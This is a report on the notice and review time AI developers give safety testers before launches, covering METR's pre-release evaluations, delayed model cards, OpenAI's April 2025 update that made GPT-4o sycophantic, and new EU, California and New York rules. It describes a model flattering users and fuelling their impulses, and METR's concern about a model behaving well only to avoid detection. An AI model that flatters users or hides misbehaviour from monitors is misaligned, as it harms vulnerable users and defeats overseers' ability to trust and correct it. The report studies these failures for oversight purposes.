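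METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. It had few tasks long enough to measure such a model, and nobody can write and check a new set in the weeks before a launch. METR found the model's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that appeared to behave well only because it had learned to avoid detection. To distinguish such a model from one that really behaved well, METR would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing does not include.

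METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot review that was not tied to a model launch. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning. A late checkpoint cannot shorten a review like this, but the results may be out of date by the time a company wants to release its next model.

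### Outside testers and staff reviewers

These outside evaluations provide the most clearly dated evidence about testing time in this period, but they are an uncertain guide to how long a company's own reviewers had. Staff may start months earlier, during training, and they already have computer accounts and know how the model works. An outside group usually has to wait for a contract and secure access, so its testing time can be very short even when the internal review is long.

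Outside red teamers had access to successive versions of GPT-4o for more than two months before its launch in May 2024, while OpenAI's Preparedness team had about a week for its final tests. Neither period is a good measure of how much time there was to interpret the results. Outside testers know when they submitted their results, but seldom know when executives read them or whether the executives had already decided by then.

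Companies also have some control over what outsiders publish. OpenAI requires assessors to sign confidentiality agreements and get its approval to publish. It says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions about Codex-Max or GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat METR's work as formal oversight. Testers who had a worse experience may have published less.

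### Short windows and long ones

Charnock and colleagues describe what a developer gains and loses by giving outside evaluators more time. In one to three weeks, evaluators can use existing tests, public benchmarks and simple prompting to find obvious weaknesses and give some assurance that a model is within acceptable limits. The developer can keep its launch date and doesn't have to assign staff to help them for long. But evaluators usually cannot design new tests, build better software around the model or repeat tests that failed.

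A longer window, such as the 20 business days in European guidance, lets evaluators build tests for a particular model and repeat them often enough to trust the results. Charnock and colleagues point out that this can also correct false alarms, so extra time does not always make a model look more dangerous. The drawbacks are a possible delay and more work for the developer's staff. Charnock and colleagues assume the same number of evaluators for both the short and long windows, so a company could make up for some of the lost time by paying for a larger team.

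The developer may also change the model a good deal during those 20 days, so that the evaluators finish a careful study of a version customers will never use. If a company offers only early access, the testing is thorough but less relevant to the released model. Waiting for the final checkpoint solves this, but leaves less time for testing unless the company is willing to hold the launch.

Developers can get much of the benefit of both by splitting the window. Evaluators could spend the first few weeks building their tests and learning how the model fails on early checkpoints, then have a guaranteed period with the final one. METR's work on Codex-Max roughly followed this pattern, but by accident and without the guarantee. If OpenAI had promised a full week with the corrected final checkpoint, the bug it reported on 12 November would have moved the due date for results to 19 November, the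 date METR's *Evaluation reports* gives for the finished evaluation.

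## 2025: secret projects, previews and updates that did not trigger full review

Reviewers can use a testing window only if they know that a model exists and someone has decided that its release needs a review. In 2025 OpenAI limited which employees could know about its unreleased projects. Google and OpenAI also labeled newly released models "experimental" or "not a frontier model" to explain why the usual safety reports were late or missing. In April OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, expecting the change to be subtle, and had to withdraw the update within days.

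### Who may know about a project

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had tightened its internal security. One measure was "tenting", which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes as limiting information about a project to the employees cleared for it. The limits covered code, data and conversations between teams. OpenAI had used tenting for o1, the reasoning model codenamed Strawberry that it previewed in September 2024. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that only staff cleared for o1 could discuss it in shared parts of the office. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that even senior staff could be shut out of a colleague's project.

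The security case for this is strong. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that in 2024 American authorities had warned technology start-ups that China and other adversaries were trying harder to get their sensitive data. US prosecutors had also charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies. Secrets also get out by accident. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had left information about an unreleased model in an unsecured data store, and noted that AI coding tools make such files easier to find.

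OpenAI sped up its measures after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that, according to OpenAI, had learned from the answers of OpenAI's models. Tenting does little to prevent such copying, because a rival needs only the answers of a model that is already public. It is more useful against an employee who copies files or reveals too much in conversation. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was not responding to any particular breach.

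Other companies restrict information in similar ways. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that his company shared its more efficient training methods only with those who needed to know them. If all thousand people in a company know every secret, he argued, "I guarantee you have a leaker", and a spy as well. Safety testers can often work without knowing these methods, but they need the launch date, the right checkpoint and some idea of how capable the developers expect the model to be. In principle, a company could share all of this and still protect the methods competitors would most like to steal.

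OpenAI's early version of tenting apparently made it difficult to share only part of a project. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. Under such a rule, a project lead who wants a biologist's help with one test has to let the biologist into the whole project, and may put off asking. The same person said OpenAI later let more people see the parts they needed without showing them the rest.

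No public evidence shows that OpenAI kept safety staff out of these projects. The press accounts describe slower work and frustrated teams in general, and do not mention reviewers. Two directors on OpenAI's safety committee said that o1 had gone through rigorous evaluations, so some testers must have had access before the release. It is unclear when they got it. A reviewer cleared when the model is nearly finished may have only days to prepare, instead of the months available to one cleared at the start.

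Calvin French-Owen, an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, wrote that staff did nearly everything on Slack, where permissions determined what each person could see. He regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company told employees, according to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos*. When he asked about the plan for the next quarter, someone told him "this doesn't exist". Small groups started projects without asking permission, and three or four prototypes of the coding agent Codex were circulating before the company decided to launch one. His team then built the product in seven weeks.

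French-Owen was not a safety reviewer, and reviewers may have had better information than he did. He also saw a good deal of work on practical dangers such as biological weapons and self-harm. But his account suggests that reviewers can get late notice even when nobody is keeping a secret. If no plan exists for the next quarter, nobody can put the launches on a shared calendar, and a reviewer who sees four prototypes can't tell which ones will reach customers.

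Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* describes a journalist's 2025 visit to the research lab at Meta's headquarters. A couple of dozen researchers worked beside chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's desk, in a separate area that required a special badge. Zuckerberg said he did not give them deadlines. This removes one cause of rushed testing, but it also leaves reviewers without a date to plan around. The article does not say whether Meta's safety reviewers could enter the area.

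### Gemini 2.5 Pro, an "experimental" model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and called it experimental. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) called it the company's most intelligent model and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card with the release.

On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, both during development and in separate "assurance evaluations", and that more safety information was coming. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no model card a week later. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and by then was calling the model a preview. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report once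 the 2.5 series was generally available. A longer report appeared in late June.

Google said it publishes one technical report for each family of models, and only for models it considers past the experimental stage. It also keeps some safety findings for a separate audit, according to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025). Google called any suggestion that it had broken its public commitments "inaccurate". It had promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish safety reports for all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art, and it made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

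Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought the delay had two possible explanations. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have finished them and adopted a new policy of withholding the results until every user had the model. He also worried about the promise of one report per model family, because a version trained further for coding or cybersecurity can behave quite differently from the original.

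In August, 63 British parliamentarians signed *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive. It was written by PauseAI UK, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. The signatories argued that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense", whatever the company calls it. They asked Google to name the outside testers for each release and give the exact dates of their work. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Google DeepMind replied that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. This answered a question the company had left open in April. But it gave no dates, so the institute may have done some or all of its work after 25 March.

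The card's late publication does not prove that testing was late, because writing the card, checking it and removing anything that would help an attacker can all happen after the tests are finished. Google also said at the time that it had tested the model before release, and no reviewer has publicly contradicted this. But if Google had published the card on 25 March, readers would have known that the tests described in it were complete by then.

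A preview can make a release safer if the company limits the number of users and monitors them. Google placed some limits on the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by mid-April it was also making the model widely available to American college students. A dangerous answer is just as dangerous in a preview, so a trial on that scale needs much the same review as a full launch.

Companies can also easily bring previews forward. On 6 May, Google released an improved version of Gemini 2.5 Pro "a couple of weeks early" because developers had liked the previous one (Kilpatrick, 2025, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*). Google updated the model card three days later. Unless the safety tests were already complete, reviewers who had planned around the original date could have lost up to two weeks.

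Google was more patient with Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro considers several hypotheses before it answers. Google said in *Gemini 2.5* that it was taking extra time for safety evaluations and expert advice because Deep Think was "defining the frontier". Google was willing to wait when it considered a model to be at the frontier, so it matters who makes that judgment and how early reviewers hear about it.

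### GPT-4.1 and the moving frontier

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, and said it did not plan to publish one. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. Those two models came out two days later, with a system card.

The objection is that GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, the model it was meant to improve on. OpenAI advertised that paid graders preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 to those built by GPT-4o 80% of the time. After testing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI had rated its persuasion risk as borderline medium. Kahn and Nolan point out that outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed a threshold that GPT-4o had stayed below.

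OpenAI could have defended itself by comparing GPT-4.1 with o3. Its Safety Advisory Group had placed o3 below the High threshold, so a weaker model should be below it too. This is a good argument about risks in areas such as biology and hacking, provided someone had checked that o3 was stronger in those areas and not just on "many benchmarks".

The same reasoning doesn't work for safeguards, because a less capable model may be easier to trick. On StrongReject, an academic test of how well a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards, GPT-4.1 scored 0.23, behind both o3 and the smaller GPT-4o mini. It scored 0.96 on a set of such attempts written by people. VentureBeat reported these scores when GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT in May, a month after developers got it. They show that OpenAI ran safety tests even though it didn't publish a system card, but they don't show when it ran them.

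If "frontier" means close to a company's best model, the standard moves every time the company releases a better one. A model that would have received a full review last year can go without one this year, even though it is just as dangerous. This matters more under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted the day after GPT-4.1's release, because whether a model is reviewed now depends largely on whether it counts as frontier. A fixed threshold would avoid the problem but require more reviews as ordinary models improve.

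### The update that flattered its users

In the year after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. The model was still ChatGPT's default in spring 2025, and the update released on 24 and 25 April made it sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user asked in jest about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

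A week later, OpenAI explained in unusual detail what had gone wrong. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a user, and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

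The company describes four kinds of checks that it runs before releasing an update to all users. The A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, comes after the safety checks.

| Check | What it covers | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing | How the model behaves in conversation, as judged by experienced staff | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
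| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and use among a small number of users | Users liked it |

Only the safety evaluations could block a launch, and they were not designed to find sycophancy. OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, but had no launch test for it. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots but had not yet turned that work into a check on new versions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

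OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against good scores and satisfied users. It launched the update, and later admitted that this had been "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the model's flattery was obvious. Staff changed its standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What the testers had noticed

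Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, some with the company's permission and others anonymously. The testers' warning sounds much more specific in their account than in OpenAI's. Engineers had made many candidate versions and picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. One of these, later known as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day.

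The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH. A member of the team told the newspaper that HH had felt off. It did too much to keep a conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in May that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style.

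Only the original messages would settle the disagreement between the two accounts. Both could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but described it as a problem of tone in its formal feedback. The employees may also remember their warning as clearer than it was, now that events have proved them right. And OpenAI had some reason to make the warning sound vague, because that would make ignoring it easier to excuse.

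The timing of the team's check may also have weakened its case. If Model Behavior tried HH after the A/B test, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, it had to argue against a version that users had already chosen. OpenAI lists hands-on testing before the A/B test, though it does not say it always follows that order.

The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI returned to GG, the version it had released in late March, because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman described on X as too sycophantic. In March, he and other leaders had received strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. He asked colleagues to look into it, but a month later OpenAI still had no launch test for the behaviour.

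The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for less than a week, so it is unlikely to explain many of these cases, and it is unclear from the newspaper's count how many would have happened anyway. Even so, the cases are a reason to assess a chatbot's personality in safety reviews as well as product reviews.

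### When an impression should stop a launch

OpenAI had reasonable grounds for trusting the A/B test results over its hands-on testers. Such testers are few and have their own tastes, and a new personality often feels wrong to people used to the old one. If any tester could stop an update by disliking it, OpenAI would release very few. An A/B test draws on far more people, who use the product for their own purposes.

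In this case, though, the A/B test was badly suited to finding the fault, because flattery makes people like a product. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, and the A/B test results it looked at included the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well. The testers' view was more independent evidence, even though it came from fewer people and wasn't quantified.

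Like the Thiokol engineers before the Challenger launch, the testers bore the burden of proof. They could not point to a failed test because OpenAI's launch process had never included one for sycophancy. They had access to the model and enough time to notice that something was wrong, so earlier warning of the launch would have helped only if they had used the extra time to build such a test, or if their judgement had carried more weight.

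OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions even when the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates. But it did not say who could block a launch, or how strong a tester's impression would have to be to justify blocking one, so a tester with a vague worry still has to persuade the people who want to release the update.

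A workable rule would let a tester's objection start a short, fixed pause, during which staff write a test for the suspected fault. Delaying a routine update by a few days does little harm, because customers can keep using the old version. For HH, staff could have given the model a few dozen bad business plans and counted how often it praised them. They would have needed to compare the results with those of versions older than GG, because GG was already too eager to please. If OpenAI had compared each update only with the previous one, it could have got used to a little more flattery each time.

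GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, was less flattering and validating. Stanford University psychiatrists, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested both models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

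## 2025 and 2026: reporting standards and laws on review time

Most of what the public knows about review time at AI companies has come from anonymous staff, lawsuits and outside testers. In August 2025 a group of researchers proposed that companies publish how much time their reviews get. Europe, California and New York also adopted rules for frontier developers that year. These rules all deal with safety reviews in some way, but none gives a company's own reviewers a firm right to notice of a release or time to review it.

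### Publishing the number of days

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a voluntary standard for what an AI company should publish about its tests for chemical and biological dangers so that outsiders can judge the tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, several of whom work at METR, SecureBio or the AI policy research group GovAI, wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

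One item covers how long the relevant teams had to consider the test results before deployment. To meet the minimum, a company must say something about this time, and it can choose which team counts as relevant. A sentence admitting that time was short would probably be enough. For full credit, the company must give a rough figure, such as a range of dates, a number of days, or the equivalent in full-time work.

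McCaslin and colleagues reason that testing for dangerous abilities is still a young science, so people need time to work out what a result means. In their view, allowing only a few hours or days before release "signals a hurried approach to risk management". They cite the press reports about GPT-4o and o3 as evidence that this has happened.

They also wrote a sample answer that would earn full credit. In it, an imaginary company finishes its tests by 23 December 2024. The evaluation team discusses the results from 1 to 15 January and then sends its recommendation to the company's leaders, who release the model on 25 January. The company reports two weeks of discussion, although 33 days passed between the end of testing and the release. The two-week figure is more accurate because nobody was discussing the results over the holidays.

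The sample answer doesn't say when the leaders decided. The company could have published the same dates whether they decided on 20 January, with the team's recommendation in front of them, or on 10 January, while the team was still discussing the results and its advice would come too late to matter. A company would have to add the date of the decision to show that its reviewers had a real chance to influence the release.

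STREAM is a reporting standard, so a company that gave its reviewers only one afternoon would still get full credit if it disclosed that. Presumably the hope is that few companies would want to disclose such a short review. To help readers judge a review, the standard also requires a company to name the exact version of the model it tested, which would settle some arguments about checkpoints, and to report any notable disagreements among its staff about the results. If Google had followed a similar rule about disagreements for Bard in 2023, its public report would have mentioned the reviewers' objection to the launch.

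### Three model reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compared three companies' reports with the standard. The reports, among the most detailed available, were OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4, and the longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google DeepMind published in June.

For most of the tests, two analysts separately marked each item as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. A single analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three analysts then met to settle disagreements, by vote if necessary, and sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams for comment.

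Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Results varied a good deal within and between reports. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its biology tests, but 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for a single test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

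These totals do not show how the companies did on review time, which is only one of the 23 criteria. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti helped write STREAM, so they were judging the companies by their own idea of a good report. The companies had also published all three reports before the standard existed. The comparison is therefore a useful picture of reporting in early 2025, but it does not show whether companies will follow STREAM now that they know about it.

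Reed and colleagues also give an example of why results take time to interpret. OpenAI tested o3 on virology questions that each had one correct choice, and it scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which made the test, later tried both models on a harder format in which they had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reviewer who had only OpenAI's result could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. The single-answer format may have been too easy to show the difference.

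More recent reports sometimes contain helpful dates. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, says an early version became available inside the company on 24 February 2026. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Staff therefore had some version of it for six weeks before the announcement, but the dates don't show when the test results were ready or when executives made their decision.

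### Europe's 20 working days

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed.

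That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the European market, and to send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the same date. The company may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it has already sent an interim report that includes its reasons for going ahead, and if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. The extension doesn't apply to the risk assessment, which must still be complete before the launch.

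The Code's most quoted number is 20 business days. It applies to a company's own evaluation teams as well as to outside evaluators, though people usually mention it in connection with the latter. Both need enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults in them, run them and analyse the results. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days suitable for most risks and most ways of testing.

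Four working weeks is longer than most of the testing windows with known dates, including OpenAI's week with GPT-4o and METR's three weeks with o3. But the Code gives the 20 days only as an example, so a shorter window does not by itself breach it. OpenAI could argue, sometimes correctly, that an experienced tester needs less time to repeat a familiar test.

Under the example, a company could also give testers 20 days with early checkpoints and only two with the final one. The period includes time for testers to analyse their results but none for executives to read them. A company does not need outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

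The Code has no rule about when a company must tell its reviewers that a release is coming. In practice, a company that follows the example of giving testers four weeks with a model will also give them some notice. The only deadline the Code counts back from the launch is for the company's safety framework, which the company must approve at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Reviewers could still hear about the model itself much later than that.

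The Code is stronger on access. Evaluation teams should get the version with the fewest safeguards, details of how the developers set up the model, earlier test results, enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers to help when something breaks. The people responsible for managing risk should also have "access to information and knowledge". A company that signed the Code would have trouble justifying keeping its risk staff out of a secret project until the last week.

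One way to satisfy the Code on independence includes giving at least one senior executive the job of monitoring risk and no responsibility for research or products. This role resembles the technical authority that the Columbia investigators recommended for NASA. Unlike a regulator, the executive gets no power to stop a launch. The company itself judges whether a model's risks are acceptable, and if it decides they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

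Samwald and colleagues also want companies to let staff challenge decisions about risk, set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and not retaliate against people who give regulators information about dangers. They list all of these as examples of a healthy risk culture, so companies have considerable freedom in how they meet them.

### California's duty to publish

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has a copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, counting any later fine-tuning, and places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It does not cover models trained with less computing power, however capable they are.

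These large developers must publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The only date the law requires in it is the model's release date, so a company can comply without revealing how long its review took.

Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to outsiders for use, whatever it calls the release. Giving access to people whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model does not count. This definition closes one of the gaps that appeared in 2025. If the law had been in force that March and had covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google could not have put off its report by calling the model experimental.

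It is less clear when an update needs a new report, because each company explains in its own framework how big a change must be to require one. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users would probably have fallen outside SB 53 anyway, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks committed by a model without meaningful supervision, or a model escaping control.

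The law's closest thing to a review gate is a requirement that a large developer's framework explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a frontier model or let its own staff use it widely. But Delaney and colleagues observe that the law sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a company could presumably write that one manager reads the results on the morning of the launch.

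SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it writes and forbids materially misleading statements about whether it has done so. This gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. If a company promises its reviewers ten days and gives them nine, it may have broken the law, while a company that promises "appropriate" time is much safer. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just reaches the revenue threshold.

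SB 53 also covers internal deployment, though mostly after the fact. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but legislators replaced this with confidential summaries, according to a California Assembly analysis. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement, a period that could have fallen entirely between two quarterly summaries.

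### Protection for people who speak up

SB 53's whistleblower provisions may give more practical help to a reviewer who thinks a launch is unsafe. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers must set up an anonymous internal channel for certain employees to raise concerns about catastrophic risk, and must tell these employees their rights. From January 2027, the state's attorney general will publish anonymized yearly figures on the reports employees make under the law.

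This addresses some of what the signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter wanted. A tester who had a week for work that needed a month now has a way to warn the company that it may have missed a catastrophic danger. But a warning does not stop the launch, and it may come too late if the tester learned of the launch only days before. It is also hard to complain anonymously when only a few people know the test results.

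According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators dropped contractors from the protections. That matters for safety testing because companies bring in many outside experts for it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. Some of these experts may know more about a particular danger than anyone on staff, but they depend on their contracts, which often include confidentiality terms.

### New York's revised law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. She complained that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

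The amendments brought New York's RAISE Act much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* concludes that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. Delaney and colleagues find that the duties on internal use are also substantially the same. The RAISE Act is therefore unlikely to give reviewers in New York more notice or time than reviewers in California get.

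Without passing another law, New York might still be able to require companies to report when their reviewers received a model. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the authority to write rules for frontier developers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Whether that authority covers such a requirement would depend largely on how officials read the amended law, since Hochul's stated purpose was to bring it into line with California's.

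| Rules | Notice to internal reviewers | Time for review | Veto for internal reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No set period | Enough to do the work competently, with 20 business days as an example | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | No set period | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | No set period | No |

### What the companies promise

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules, so the framework is a fair test of what those rules have achieved for reviewers. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds enough safeguards. It also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and, where available, those of outside experts. But it does not guarantee the group any minimum notice or reading time.

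The framework applies to internal deployment only "in some cases", when the concern is that a model might get around OpenAI's oversight. The board's safety committee receives important changes to the framework. The older Preparedness Framework still contains the details of how the company approves a particular release.

The Safety Advisory Group, the head of Preparedness and the chief information security officer may all propose changes to the framework, although OpenAI's lawyers oversee the updates. Any of the three could formally suggest a minimum review period, which could help reviewers who want more time. If the company accepted the proposal, Californian law would require it to keep to that period.

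Amazon is more exact about who hears the results. Its evaluation team must report any test in which a model crosses a critical threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of the team that developed it, the chief security officer and a company lawyer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes this as one of the clearer rules of its kind. The rule ensures that bad news reaches people who can act on it, including at least one who isn't responsible for shipping the model. But it doesn't help testers find out that a launch is coming, and it covers only results that cross the threshold, so a tester who runs out of time before finding such a result has nothing to report under it.

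Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer about the company's own organisation, referring to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. It is more specific about governments, listing the kinds of information the company aims to share with them if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk to public safety. Google may well have detailed internal rules, but the framework doesn't identify who in the company would hear an objection.

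### Grades for challenging management

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI published grades for the frameworks of 12 companies, based on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The median governance score was slightly higher, at 20%.

One criterion was whether the company has people who can push back on management's decisions. No company scored above 50%.

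| Score for challenging management | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA |
| 25% | Anthropic, Meta |
| 10% or below | The other seven, including Google DeepMind, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI |

OpenAI earned its 50% for its Safety Advisory Group, and lost marks because leadership can act without the group. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a governance board that could plausibly challenge management. NVIDIA's score seems generous, since it rests on interviews with engineering teams about a model's abilities and threats. These interviews are sensible, but they don't give engineers a right to object.

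Anthropic scored 25% because it asked for feedback at its own discretion and had no permanent group whose job was to disagree. It scored 90% on letting staff speak up, because employees could report breaches of its policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the company planned a route to the board for complaints about that officer. OpenAI scored 25% on the same measure because it mentioned a whistleblower policy in its framework but made no promise against retaliation. These grades predate OpenAI's new framework and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

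Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, so they are generally much clearer about who makes the decision than about who is allowed to dispute it. All 12 scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

Stelling and colleagues admit that grading involves judgement, and that a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents. A company with a low score may have a persistent head of security whose objections are heeded. But reviewers who join later, or who face a less receptive chief executive, can't rely on an unwritten custom. SB 53 may also keep scores low, because a company takes on legal risk with every firm promise it publishes.

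### Should there be a fixed minimum?

A fixed review period can easily become a formality. A company required to give its reviewers 20 working days could begin the period by sharing an early checkpoint, hand over the final version on day 19, and still have records showing full compliance. Executives might also treat the minimum as the normal length of a review and schedule every launch for day 21, even when a model has unfamiliar abilities.

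Waiting can also do harm. After OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, it needed about 24 hours to restore an earlier version. If it had been required to give reviewers four weeks before any change, users would have had the faulty version until late May. Security flaws are even more urgent to fix, because attackers can exploit them during the wait.

These are good arguments against a badly written rule, but a carefully written one could avoid most of the problems. The review period could start only when reviewers receive the version that customers will get. The rule could let a company immediately return to a version it had already reviewed, and add an urgent safeguard after a quick check for side effects. The European Code already has some of this flexibility, because the review time depends on the risk and the method, and a company may reuse earlier results that still apply.

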